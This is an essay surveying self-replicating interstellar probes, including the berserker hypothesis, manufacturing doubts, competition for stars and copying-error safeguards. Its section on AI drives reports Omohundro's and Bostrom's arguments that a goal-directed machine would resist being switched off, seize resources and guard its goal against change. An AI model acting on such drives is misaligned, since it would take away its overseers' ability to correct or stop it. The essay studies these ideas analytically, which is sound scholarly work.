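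In his 1983 paper "The Great Silence", the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin considered the possibility that someone has already sent out such machines. The paper discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many old stars. Most solutions have to explain why civilizations are rare, don't travel or keep quiet. In the deadly-probes scenario, civilizations may be common and may broadcast at first, but self-replicating probes destroy each one soon after it discovers radio.

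This explanation needs only one civilization to behave badly, because its replicators could carry out their program across the galaxy long after it was gone, whatever other civilizations intended. Borgue and Hein cite an estimate that a probe travelling at about a tenth of the speed of light could lead to millions of probes across the Milky Way in half a million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

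The idea is now better known as the berserker hypothesis, after Saberhagen's stories, which began in 1963. In those stories, automated shipyards build the warships, so the replicator is the fleet and shipyards together, not the individual warship.

Ellery models first contact as a prisoner's dilemma to explain why a civilization might choose this strategy. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Attacking first may save a civilization from hostile neighbours, and it removes a possible future rival if the neighbours are peaceful. When the players meet only once and know nothing about each other's behaviour, both attack, although peace would have been better for both.

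The argument assumes that the attack works, takes few resources and provokes no retaliation. A failed attack would turn a peaceful neighbour into an enemy, and a third civilization might see the attack and regard the attacker as a threat. The players would also probably meet more than once. A probe that spends a thousand years in a system has time to observe how its neighbours behave, and repeated encounters can make cooperation the better strategy.

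The obvious objection to the berserker hypothesis is that life on Earth still exists. Centauri Dreams says that berserkers may not yet classify humans as advanced enough to destroy, but that more likely there are none nearby. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute strengthened the objection, arguing that even slowly replicating berserkers, if they could destroy civilizations elsewhere, would very probably have reached and destroyed humanity already.

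Earth's survival is strong evidence against berserkers that attack any living planet. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, which astronomers elsewhere could take as a sign of life, so such berserkers would have had plenty of time to notice. Earth's survival is much weaker evidence against berserkers that wait for radio signals, because people began regular broadcasting only about a century ago. A berserker that set out as soon as it received those signals and flew at REPRO's speed could have arrived by now only from within about ten light years.

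A defender of Armstrong and Sandberg's conclusion could reply that if replicators had spread thoroughly, they would not need to make the journey, because one would already be in the solar system. That is a fair reply, but it assumes that the replicators left a probe in every system. The evidence is also biased, because only people whose planet has survived can discuss the question. They would observe a surviving planet even if most others had been destroyed.

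The berserker hypothesis and an empty galaxy are both consistent with the silence, but an empty galaxy requires no hidden machines. The physicist Frank Tipler and the astronomer Carl Sagan disputed a separate question, whether the absence of replicators of any kind shows that humans are alone. If a copying error could turn a peaceful probe into a berserker, not every berserker would need a hostile builder.

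### Could anyone build one?

All of this assumes that an interstellar replicator is possible. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (July 2026), Marinko complains that discussions of such probes give a single sentence to the hardest part, mining local material and building a copy. He accepts that physics does not forbid it, but raises four doubts about the industrial processes involved.

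Concentrating ore comes first. On Earth, industry separates useful minerals from waste using gravity, water and air, which asteroids largely lack. Magnetic and electrostatic methods might work, but nobody has demonstrated them at industrial scale in such low gravity, and Marinko says they work poorly on fine, clinging dust. REPRO has the same problem, because gravity on its moon is less than 1% of Earth's. Freitas based his refineries' performance on a proposed aluminium plant that would use lunar soil, then assumed they would do ten times better.

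Furnaces are the next difficulty, because a furnace needs a lining that can withstand great heat, and making that lining takes another furnace. The probe could bring the first furnace, but the system must be able to make replacement linings from local rock for as long as it operates. Marinko knows of no study that has worked through this loop step by step.

Marinko's third doubt concerns closure, the factory's ability to make all its own parts. NASA's team had suggested importing the last few per cent of parts, known as "vitamins". Marinko objects that these are the hardest to make, and that they include precision bearings, sensors and even wire insulation as well as chips. Nearly all wire insulation is plastic, which on Earth comes from the petrochemical industry. One reader replied that some meteorites are 3 to 5% organic matter, and REPRO would also collect carbon from the giant planet's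 atmosphere. The factory would therefore have raw carbon, but it would still need all the processes that turn it into flexible insulation.

Marinko doubts that anyone could shrink a chip industry into "Freitas' original 100-ton seed", which was the seed of the lunar factory. Freitas himself found the same problem with REPRO's larger seed. He calculated that SEED's machines for making electronics would have to weigh about 700 tonnes, well over the mass of SEED. His solution was to send ordinary manufacturing robots, let them multiply for 267 years, and then rearrange their parts into machines that make chips. This works in theory because he assumed that both kinds of machine consist of much the same modules, which Marinko would have good reason to question.

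The last doubt is about ageing. Marinko imagines voyages of tens of thousands of years, during which radiation damages materials, solder joints slowly change and metal whiskers cause short circuits. Engineers have only about 50 years' experience of running machines in deep space, mainly from the two Voyager probes. REPRO avoids part of this problem by reaching Barnard's star in about 50 years, but SEED and FACTORY must then work for another thousand years. Freitas allowed for 154,000 tonnes of spare parts and repair shops during FACTORY's 500 years of production. He got this figure by extending Daedalus's repair rate for a 50-year mission, and nobody knows whether that rate would stay the same for 500 years.

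Ellery's work is the most optimistic answer to such doubts, although both of his papers came out before Marinko's article. In the 2022 paper, he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print circuits for neural networks from a similar range of materials. He thinks suitable materials should be available in every star system, and concludes that self-replicating machines, and even universal constructors, are feasible.

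He also simplifies Freitas's factory. Electrochemical processing could combine some of the refining steps, and 3D printing could combine part of the manufacturing with assembly. Making parts only when needed would remove the need for warehouses. A probe that used no fuel, such as a sail pushed by a laser, would not need the floating fuel collectors or the tankers.

This would remove a lot of machinery, including the fuel collectors, the largest single item in FACTORY's mass. It also partly answers Marinko's third doubt, because circuits that a machine can print might replace chips that need a modern plant. But it does not give the complete account he asks for, covering every process from raw rock to finished part with nothing brought from Earth. A printed motor is one component of such a system, and Ellery claims only that its materials could "potentially" come from space. "Imminent" seems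 too strong a word for these machines while that account is missing.

Ellery argues in a 2025 paper that individual probes can age and fail without stopping the expansion, as long as the population replicates faster than it fails. For REPRO, this depends on how long each FACTORY lasts. If each FACTORY launches one probe and then stops working, the population can never grow, and a single failure ends that line of descent. If it launches nine, the population grows as long as more than one probe in nine succeeds. Durable factories could therefore make up for unreliable probes, but each success still requires a complete copy, so Marinko's doubts about manufacturing still apply.

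Those doubts apply to explorers, settlers and berserkers alike, since all of them have to mine materials and copy themselves, but not to a fast probe that a civilization builds at home and aims at a planet. If interstellar replication proves too difficult but interstellar flight does not, a civilization could still attack its neighbours with such probes, although it would have to build every one itself.

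## Whether replication favours some purposes over others

Even if every copy is perfect and all of a replicator's descendants inherit its original mission program unchanged, replication might still favour some purposes over others. All replicators share certain needs, and meeting those needs might make them behave alike. A replicator intelligent enough to plan might examine its purpose and reject it. If several designs compete for the same stars, those that do little except spread might crowd out the rest.

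### What every replicator has to do

A replicator has to gather matter and energy to build each copy. It has to keep its instructions readable until it has followed and copied them. It also has to keep copying itself, or its line will end when the last machine wears out. A probe that studies microbes and a probe that exterminates them share these needs.

A replicator's needs rule out a few missions. For example, it cannot obey an instruction to leave all matter where it found it. Even a peaceful replicator takes material that somebody else might want. But its needs don't determine what it does with the rest of its time and material.

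Replicators also face the same hazards whatever their purpose. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues that the spread of probes might not stay exponential, because each line has to survive one hazard after another. He suggests that the number of survivors follows a power law like the one A. J. Lotka found in 1926 for scientists' publications. With an exponent of 2, close to Lotka's, a hundredth as many lines would survive ten hazards as survive one. This is an analogy, and Peacock says it needs more study. A growing population can replace its losses, so hazards may slow its spread without stopping it.

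### Different goals, similar means

A simple replicator gathers material and guards its instructions because it is programmed to, but a more intelligent machine might work out for itself that it should. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted.

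His example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If somebody unplugs the robot, it will win no more games, so a robot that plans ahead has a reason to prevent this. Money and computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire both, by theft if necessary. If somebody changed its goal to include checkers, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. All of this follows from the goal of winning at chess and an ability to work out how, without anybody programming it in.

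Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, points out that a system can protect itself by making copies and dispersing them, since losing one copy then matters less. He also expects such systems to explore space, where most resources are, and to try to reach every region first.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from intermediate goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve its final goals. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include survival, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Bostrom avoids calling them "drives" because the word suggests an urge, and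 people with very different aims file tax returns though few feel an urge to do so.

Self-replicating probes are among his examples. Once an agent can build one that works, it can gradually settle much of the observable universe, if nobody lives there, by launching that single probe. Because this takes so few resources, expansion could be worthwhile even for an agent with modest goals. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences for it. An agent that had to make 32 paperclips could use the extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made them correctly, as long as it had no better use for them.

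Bostrom argues that many different purposes could lead to replication. If he is right, an observer who discovered a replicator would learn very little about its purpose, because makers of paperclips, gardens and weapons would all have had a reason to build one. The argument also makes a harmless purpose less reassuring. A machine built only to calculate the digits of pi could still take apart a moon that its neighbours needed, to use the material for computers.

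Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in leading arguments that AI systems will seek power. A modest objection is enough to limit the thesis for replicators, because the drawbacks of something useful for most goals can still outweigh its benefits in a particular case. Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it with few resources, or for latecomers who find that others have already taken everything. He also says that powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

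A final goal can also rule out the usual means. If a probe's makers told it to build ten copies and no more, and ranked that rule above everything else, it would have no reason to build an eleventh, even with extra resources. Intermediate goals therefore make some behaviour likely by default, but the makers can write exceptions and still choose the final goal.

### Whether intelligence would correct a bad goal

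Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis implies that neither a hostile civilization nor its victims could count on its probe becoming too intelligent to remain hostile.

Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, but these exclusions don't rule out exploring, settling or destroying.

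Armstrong defends this narrower thesis by showing what denying it would imply. If no highly intelligent machine could have the goal of sterilising every living planet, then a human society that tried for a million years to build such a machine, with vast resources and a strong incentive, would have to fail. He adds that a society can itself act like an intelligent agent, so even a society with a strong enough motive would have to be incapable of pursuing the goal effectively. That is very hard to believe, given what human societies have done.

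The thesis is almost trivial for some designs. If a machine stores its goal separately from the program that works out how to achieve it, an engineer can replace the goal alone, much as Bradley's operators could rewrite a shop's second memory. Neural networks and human brains are not so neatly divided. Armstrong argues that they too could have a very wide range of goals, but he does not claim to have proved this for every machine that people could build.

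The main objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would recognise moral truths and act on them. Armstrong cites A. Kornai, who draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that agents must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because they cannot act without them, and would contradict themselves if they denied other agents the same right. Armstrong also cites Mark Waser's view that certain moralities are "attractors" that any AI would tend towards if it started under some mild constraints.

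Bostrom replies that if beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire, as the philosopher David Hume thought, a berserker could know that killing was wrong and carry on. Even if moral beliefs can motivate on their own, a stronger desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them. Bostrom also borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

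These replies depend partly on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks that moral understanding is part of intelligence could say that Bostrom has avoided the question. The threat from a hostile probe, however, depends only on whether a machine could navigate, mine and fight without being moral. Gewirth's argument does not rule this out, even if it is sound for agents who claim rights, because a probe could protect its own freedom without claiming a right to it.

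Even if a machine could reconsider a bad goal without discovering any moral truth, it would judge the change by the goal it already had. A berserker, which is programmed to destroy life, would destroy less of it after becoming peaceful, so by its current goal the change would be a failure. A peaceful explorer has the same kind of reason to refuse to become a berserker. Goal preservation therefore protects whichever purpose came first, including one that the makers chose by mistake.

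Most exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a system that adds a desire for retribution to its goals and reveals this to its rivals to deter them. He also thinks a defeated military system would accept partly altered goals if the alternative was destruction. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it.

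A probe on its own could be an exception. Bostrom and Omohundro both note that an agent may delete part of its goals if the resources needed to store that part outweigh its likely benefit. After visiting a million lifeless systems, a probe might delete its rule about how to treat life. This would rarely be sensible, because storing the rule takes so few resources, but the makers of an Observer would have good reason to forbid it.

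The thesis is about which machines are possible, but some possible machines may be much easier to build than others. Bostrom thinks it is probably easier to give a machine a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than human values. If so, simple purposes have an advantage before replication starts.

### Wiley's test

Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilization would build self-replicating probes, because a mutated line might turn the whole galaxy into copies of itself. In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, the astronomer Wiley (2011) asks whether we can imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans doing the same to the galaxy as they explored it. If we cannot, he says, we should not fear it from advanced probes either.

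He thinks many critics accept machine intelligence for the sake of argument, then describe a machine too stupid to notice what is going wrong. A probe at least as intelligent as a person should be able to recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. The test is useful for exposing that inconsistency.

Wiley's argument is much less useful for deciding whether an intelligent probe would be benevolent, because it assumes humans who are wise as well as brilliant. If the explorers were brilliant but not wise, the answer would be less comforting. Armstrong's examples of scientists include Charles Darwin, but also Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would say that Wiley has assumed wisdom, which intelligence does not guarantee.

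Wiley considers three ways in which replication could get out of control. A malevolent civilization could release a dangerous probe on purpose, a civilization slightly ahead of ours could recklessly add replication to an otherwise ordinary probe, or a far more advanced one could send out a brilliant machine for benevolent exploration. He sets aside deliberate malice because neither side in his debate with Sagan and Newman had it in mind. His test therefore does not cover a probe whose original makers wanted it to do harm.

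### The race for unclaimed stars

Competition could favour some purposes without any machine changing its goal. The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlement in which "seeds" fly to "oases", such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He makes four main assumptions:

- Colonists have varied values, or values that can change.
- Each colony acts independently.
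- The first seed to reach an unclaimed oasis gets it.
- The process continues long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

Suppose each colony launches *N* seeds, and on average one in *A* survives the journey. Each colony then founds *G* = *N*/*A* new ones. If *G* is above 1 at the leading edge, colonies there have resources to spare. One of them could use its surplus to spread faster, for example by launching sooner with fewer seeds. Its descendants would pull ahead and, as long as *G* was still above 1, multiply. They would become the new leading edge, where the same thing could happen again.

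This ends when *G* falls to 1. Each colony at the edge then uses all its resources for speed, and on average only one of its seeds survives to found another colony. A colony that used any of its resources for another purpose would fall behind.

The seeds would have to be extremely tough. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the risk over each stretch raises the odds to their square root, one in a million. A million of the tougher seeds would then produce as many survivors, on average, as a trillion ordinary ones.

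Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the colonization front instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. *The Great Filter* makes the same point, that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered.

Selection of this kind changes how common each program is without rewriting any of them. If copying is perfect, all the variety has to come from the first makers. A galaxy with a single maker and a single design would have nothing to select between, so even slow and wasteful probes would face no competition from better designs.

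Rival makers could also agree not to race. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Hanson observes that biologists can use selection to predict behaviour because living things compete with little large-scale coordination. An agreement would be hard to enforce on probes already light years away, so the makers would have to write it into the first program.

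Even without an agreement, the fastest design might not take everything. Hanson allows for slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who would use what the first wave left behind. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half as much volume, since 0.79³ is roughly a half.

### What it costs to keep another purpose

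In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that colonists could keep other values and still compete in such a race with very little disadvantage. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians should behave almost exactly like Locusts until they have reached the most distant places they can, and only then start on their real purpose.

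Until that point, they only have to store and copy some additional instructions. An interstellar probe already needs an enormous amount of information for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman suggested that instructions for a later purpose might add one part in a billion to that information and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Dust, accidents and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. These proportions are guesses, but the extra burden does look small, since the entire description of Freitas's interstellar probe, REPRO, would now fit on a memory card.

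Missions that start immediately slow replication more than those that start later, and the effect compounds. A population that starts with one probe and keeps doubling matches the Milky Way's roughly 10¹¹ stars after about 36.5 doublings (2³⁶·⁵ ≈ 10¹¹). If a mission makes each doubling take 1% longer, its population completes only 36.5/1.01 ≈ 36.1 doublings in the same time and is smaller by a factor of 2⁰·³⁶, or about 1.3. If the two populations began with one probe each and filled the galaxy between them, the slower one would still have about 44% of the stars.

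The result is very different if the mission is more expensive or the competition lasts longer:

| Extra time per doubling | Lead of the faster line after 36.5 doublings | Lead after 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 times | About 1,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | About 2 × 10²⁷ times |
| 100% | About 316,000 times | About 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ times |

No population could grow through 1,000 doublings, since 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A lineage could double that many times only if machines kept wearing out and leaving room for new ones. Filling an empty galaxy would therefore involve too few doublings to eliminate a purpose that reduces replication by 1%, but long competition to replace old machines in a full galaxy could eliminate it.

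The middle column shows a disadvantage for missions with heavy equipment. If a shop had to build a solar plant as massive as itself before each new shop, its line might take twice as long to double. It would then have about 316,000 descendants by the time a rival line had 10¹¹.

Postponing the mission avoids this, but not every purpose can wait. A settler can plant its gardens after the race is over, but an Observer has to avoid living planets from the start, which leaves those systems open to rivals. A berserker that waits gives its victims time to arm themselves. The Eudaimonians would also have to defend their systems if any nearby Locusts tried to take the material, and Shulman's estimate of the resources needed for storage does not include those needed for a war.

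### When travel sets the pace

The doubling calculation assumes that every new factory can find a free star nearby, which soon stops being true. If REPRO's factories doubled with each cycle of about 1,050 years, they would complete 36.5 doublings in some 38,000 years. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and a probe travelling at 12% of the speed of light would take more than 800,000 years to cross it without stopping.

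There is about one star for every 250 cubic light years near the Sun. If each probe flies six light years, as REPRO would to reach Barnard's star, the factories would outnumber the stars within range after about 13 doublings, or 14,000 years. After that, only factories near the edge would have anywhere new to send a probe. Bostrom notes that the volume within reach then grows at a rate proportional to the square of the elapsed time. The total volume therefore grows with the cube of that time, and more slowly once the settled region is as thick as the galaxy's disc.

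The speed of the edge now matters more than the doubling time. In Hanson's model, the time between generations is

*T* = *s* + *δ* + *x*/*v*

where *s* is the time a colony spends at a star before it launches seeds, *δ* is the delay while a seed stops, *x* is the distance to the next star and *v* is the seed's speed. The edge advances at *x*/*T*. For REPRO, that is six light years every 1,050 years, or about 0.6% of the speed of light. It would cross the galaxy in roughly 17 million years, within the range of 4 million to 300 million years that Wiley cites from earlier studies.

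REPRO spends most of that time building, so a mission that delayed each launch by ten years would slow the edge by about 1%. If the probe could fly 1,000 light years at a time, each flight would last 8,300 years, and the same delay would slow the edge by 0.1%. Longer flights also mean fewer generations. *Space races* makes this point against Hanson's model, in which short distances between settlements allow many generations and strong selection.

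A 1% delay can matter more than the earlier factor of 1.3 suggests when two civilizations are racing to reach new stars, because whichever arrives first takes the whole star. Suppose they start ten light years apart and one spreads 1% more slowly. On the slower civilization's far side, its rival starts ten light years behind but catches up after about 1,000 light years, provided that its probes can get past the systems already settled. The slower civilization keeps what it has, but beyond that point its rival reaches new stars first. With Shulman's difference of one part in a trillion, the rival would have to travel about 10 trillion light years to catch up, which is impossible because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach.

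### How firmly each constraint holds

Very few purposes are logically incompatible with replication. A replicator's mission cannot forbid all copying, destroy the instructions before the machine has copied them, or be too complex for the machine to store. Practical constraints are stronger. A mission needs suitable materials and equipment, complicated values may be hard to program, and a machine that plans will tend to gather resources and protect its goals unless its makers prevent it. Engineers can change these constraints by changing the design or accepting a higher cost.

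The pressure to do nothing but spread applies only when different designs compete for the same unclaimed stars, no agreement restrains them and the race lasts long enough. It works against missions that take a lot of time or resources, whether they are kind or cruel. A berserker that stops at every star to build weapons loses time, as does a settler that stops to plant gardens. Competition could still favour ruthlessness if many of the stars were inhabited, because a probe that took them anyway would have more places to build than one that left them alone.

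## Whether a purpose survives repeated copying

Even if replication favoured no particular purpose, copying errors might change or destroy a probe's purpose. A probe that spread across the galaxy would have to copy its instructions about 100 billion times, over thousands of generations. In the early 1980s, Frank Tipler and Carl Sagan disagreed about whether the risk of such errors made these probes too dangerous to build.

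### Tipler against Sagan and Newman

In 1980 Tipler argued that self-replicating probes would fill the galaxy in far less time than it has existed. He concluded from their absence from the solar system that the galaxy has never had another intelligent species, since only one civilization has to launch them, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) points out. His *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) extends the conclusion to the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

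Wiley estimated how many probes ought to be here by now. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed, counting colonies separately (10⁵ to 10¹⁰), by the share that send probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each sends (one to ten) and the share of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). This gave between 100 and 100 billion probes. All of these inputs are guesses, but even the lowest estimate is well above zero, so Wiley had to explain their absence.

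Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that other civilizations may exist but would be too prudent to build the probes. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, they objected that such machines are too much like viruses. If nothing stopped its descendants, a single mutant might destroy its makers' home planet or multiply until it had used up the galaxy.

Tipler had already discussed mutations in his 1980 paper. According to Wiley, he conceded the danger but thought that engineers, unlike evolution, could plan for errors by building restrictions so deeply into the machine that any mutant would not be viable.

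A few years later, in a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler argued that an intelligent machine would be a person, and that restricting its reproduction would be as wrong as restricting a human being's because of skin colour. This is in some tension with his earlier position. He could consistently have held both views, since a mutant that never starts working never becomes a person. But his later view rules out limiting the number of healthy copies, and a cautious civilization would probably want that limit too.

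Prudence is a weak explanation for the galaxy's silence. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are not unified. With sufficiently advanced technology, a few people could build a probe despite a ban. Sagan and Newman could still be right that the probes are dangerous, depending on how often copying errors go uncorrected.

### Probes and cells

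Wiley estimates the danger by comparing probes with living cells. Filling the galaxy takes roughly one copy per star, or 10¹¹ copies. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop cancer. He concludes that the risk of a runaway probe anywhere in the galaxy should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer, even if engineers do nothing to reduce it. If a person's lifetime risk of cancer is 40%, the risk of a runaway probe is four in a million.

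This calculation assumes that copying a probe is no more error-prone than cell division. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call the comparison incorrect, because a probe would probably have complex software and many components that each correspond to a cell. The description of REPRO, Freitas's design, is about 9 × 10¹² bits long, while a dividing human cell copies about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits of DNA, so copying one probe means copying about 700 times as much information. If errors are equally likely per bit, Wiley's factor of 100,000 shrinks to about 140.

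His number of copies may also be too low, because it includes only those needed to fill the galaxy once. If the probes also replaced every factory after 5,000 years, the lifetime Freitas thought possible, they would make about 2 × 10¹⁶ copies in a billion years, twice the number of cell divisions in a human life.

Cells and probes also fail in different ways. A cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous, whereas a single wrong digit might remove a probe's limit on copying. The immune system can destroy a faulty cell, and a cancer that does develop nearly always dies with its patient. A faulty probe may be light years from anything that could stop it, and if it keeps copying itself, it can spread to other stars. Because the whole galaxy could be at risk, a level of risk that a species of billions can live with may be unacceptable for probes.

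Wiley's better argument is that the body's defences evolved without planning, so engineers should be able to improve on them. They could improve enormously on the body's defences against errors in stored instructions.

### Checking every copy

Science Frontiers, in a digest of physicists' letters replying to Tipler, mentions the worry that radiation in space could alter a probe's program and so its objectives. The usual protection against such changes is a check value, a short number that the makers calculate from the whole description and store with it. After copying the description, the parent repeats the calculation on the copy and compares the result with the stored number. The offspring can do the same before it starts its constructor. If the numbers differ, the parent tries again or the offspring stays switched off (Tipler's stillbirth).

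A 256-bit check value can take 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, different values. With a well-designed calculation, a random error in the description gives what is in effect a random value, so the chance that it matches the stored one is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Now suppose that every one of the 10¹¹ copies contains an error. The expected number of faulty copies that pass is:

10¹¹ × 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁶

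Even 2 × 10¹⁶ copies would raise this only to about 10⁻⁶¹. Wiley suggests that "a simple checksum might suffice", but that depends on the checksum's length. With a 32-bit check value, about 23 of the 10¹¹ faulty copies would pass undetected.

To keep a lineage going, a probe has to correct errors as well as detect them. If the copier got one bit in a trillion wrong, a description as long as REPRO's would pick up nine errors per copy on average. Only about one copy in 8,000 would be perfect, and the check would reject the rest. The probe could correct errors by keeping three copies of the description and using the majority value for each bit. REPRO already has six memories. The result would be wrong only if two copies had an error in the same place. That should happen in about one description in 40 billion, or two or three times while the probes fill the galaxy, and the check value would catch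 those cases. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently in each memory, which would not be true of a design fault common to all of them.

A probe does not have to be infallible, even if Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj were right that an infallible information system would take infinite energy. They made that argument in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 collection of replies to Tipler in Physics Today. Each extra bit in the check value halves the chance that a random error will pass undetected.

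The figure of 10⁻⁶⁶ still greatly underestimates the whole risk, because it covers only random errors in the description and assumes that the checker works. If one checker in a million approves everything, one copy in a million contains an error, and these faults are independent, both will occur in one copy in 10¹². Among 10¹¹ copies, the chance of at least one such case is about 10%. These failure rates are invented, but they show that a longer check value would not help once the checker was the weakest part.

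The offspring's own check would catch many of these errors. The parent builds the offspring's checker from the description, so it normally works even if the parent's is broken. An error in the part of the description that specifies the checker is more dangerous, because the offspring may then have a checker that accepts the faulty description.

A check value does not stop anyone from altering the program on purpose. Whoever rewrites the mission program can calculate a new check value to match, and every later generation will accept it. Detecting such tampering takes a secret key or a digital signature. Any mistake the makers left in the original program will also pass the check and be copied, and the check cannot detect a badly made part.

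### Errors without a changed bit

Suppose a probe copies its description perfectly but its machine tools are slightly inaccurate. The tools it builds for its offspring are less accurate, and the offspring use them to build worse ones. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that such errors could end a lineage "without a single bit being changed" in its computers.

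This qualifies von Neumann's conclusion that descendants inherit only changes to the description. They would also inherit some of the inaccuracy of the machines that built them.

Kowald's example comes from biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are themselves partly protein, so they make the protein parts of new ribosomes. Researchers in the 1960s and 1970s worked out that the outcome depends on how accurately ribosomes make proteins. Below a critical accuracy, each generation of ribosomes is worse than the one before until the cell can no longer make proteins, which they called an "error catastrophe". Above that accuracy, where living cells normally stay, the error rate settles at a stable level.

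Too little is known about self-replicating machines to model them in the same detail, so Kowald uses what he calls a toy model. After *n* generations, a probe's working condition is

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

where *q* is a number below 1. The time it takes to build a copy is

*T*(*n*) = *k*/(*S*(*n*) − *S*d)

where *S*d is the condition at which replication stops and *k* sets the overall speed. As *S* falls towards *S*d, copying takes longer and longer.

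Kowald assumes that each generation loses 5% of its function (*q* = 0.95), that replication stops when 10% is left, and that the first copy takes 500 years to make. His probes fly five light years at a time at 1% of the speed of light. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take 114,000. Replication fails after 45 generations, so the probes never get beyond 225 light years.

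The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which is assumed rather than measured. Crossing the galaxy in steps of five light years would take about 20,000 generations. A lineage would have to lose no more than about 0.01% of its function per generation to keep more than a tenth of it by the end.

A more important assumption is that every loss is permanent. Suppose instead that each generation inherits a fraction *a* of its parent's error and adds a new error *b* of its own:

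*e*(*n* + 1) = *a* × *e*(*n*) + *b*

If *a* is below 1, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1%, the error in a line that starts out accurate never goes above 2%. If *a* is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. Biologists found roughly the same threshold for ribosomes, and Kowald's formula leaves out the stable case, where *a* is below 1.

He does so deliberately. He accepts that engineers could build a probe that stays above the threshold, but thinks none would want to. Greater accuracy means rejecting more parts and building more inspection equipment, which slows copying. Even without errors, Kowald's probes would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and he doubts that any intelligent beings live for more than a few thousand. Distant stars also matter less to them as possible threats. He therefore expects engineers to choose a faster probe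 that eventually fails.

That may describe most civilizations, but Kowald's argument works only if it describes all of them. A single civilization that wanted to reach the whole galaxy could devote the resources needed for the extra accuracy, and Bostrom's arguments about resources suggest that some agents would have a reason to.

Ellery gives two answers to Kowald. The first is that error-correcting codes can protect the description. This is true, but Kowald's errors occur even when the description is perfect. The second is that precision measurement and calibration can stop manufacturing errors from building up, which does answer the objection. Engineers have long made tools more accurate than the ones they started with. A machinist can make three flat plates without a flat reference surface by comparing them in pairs and scraping away the high spots until every pair fits. A probe could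 likewise measure its parts against the wavelength of a particular colour of light, which is the same at every star. In the formula above, calibration lowers *a*. Nobody has shown that a self-replicating factory could calibrate all of its equipment this way, but Kowald has not shown that it would be especially hard.

Manufacturing errors are more likely to stop a lineage than to give it a new purpose, but they could change what a probe does before it fails. An Observer with a perfect program but a poor spectrometer might classify an inhabited planet as lifeless. It would then follow its original instructions and mine a moon it should have left alone.

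### How mutants spread

Mutation can produce competitors from a single design, whereas the race for unclaimed stars needed several from the start. If an inherited error lets a probe copy itself faster, its descendants will become more common, regardless of what their mission is or whether they still have one.

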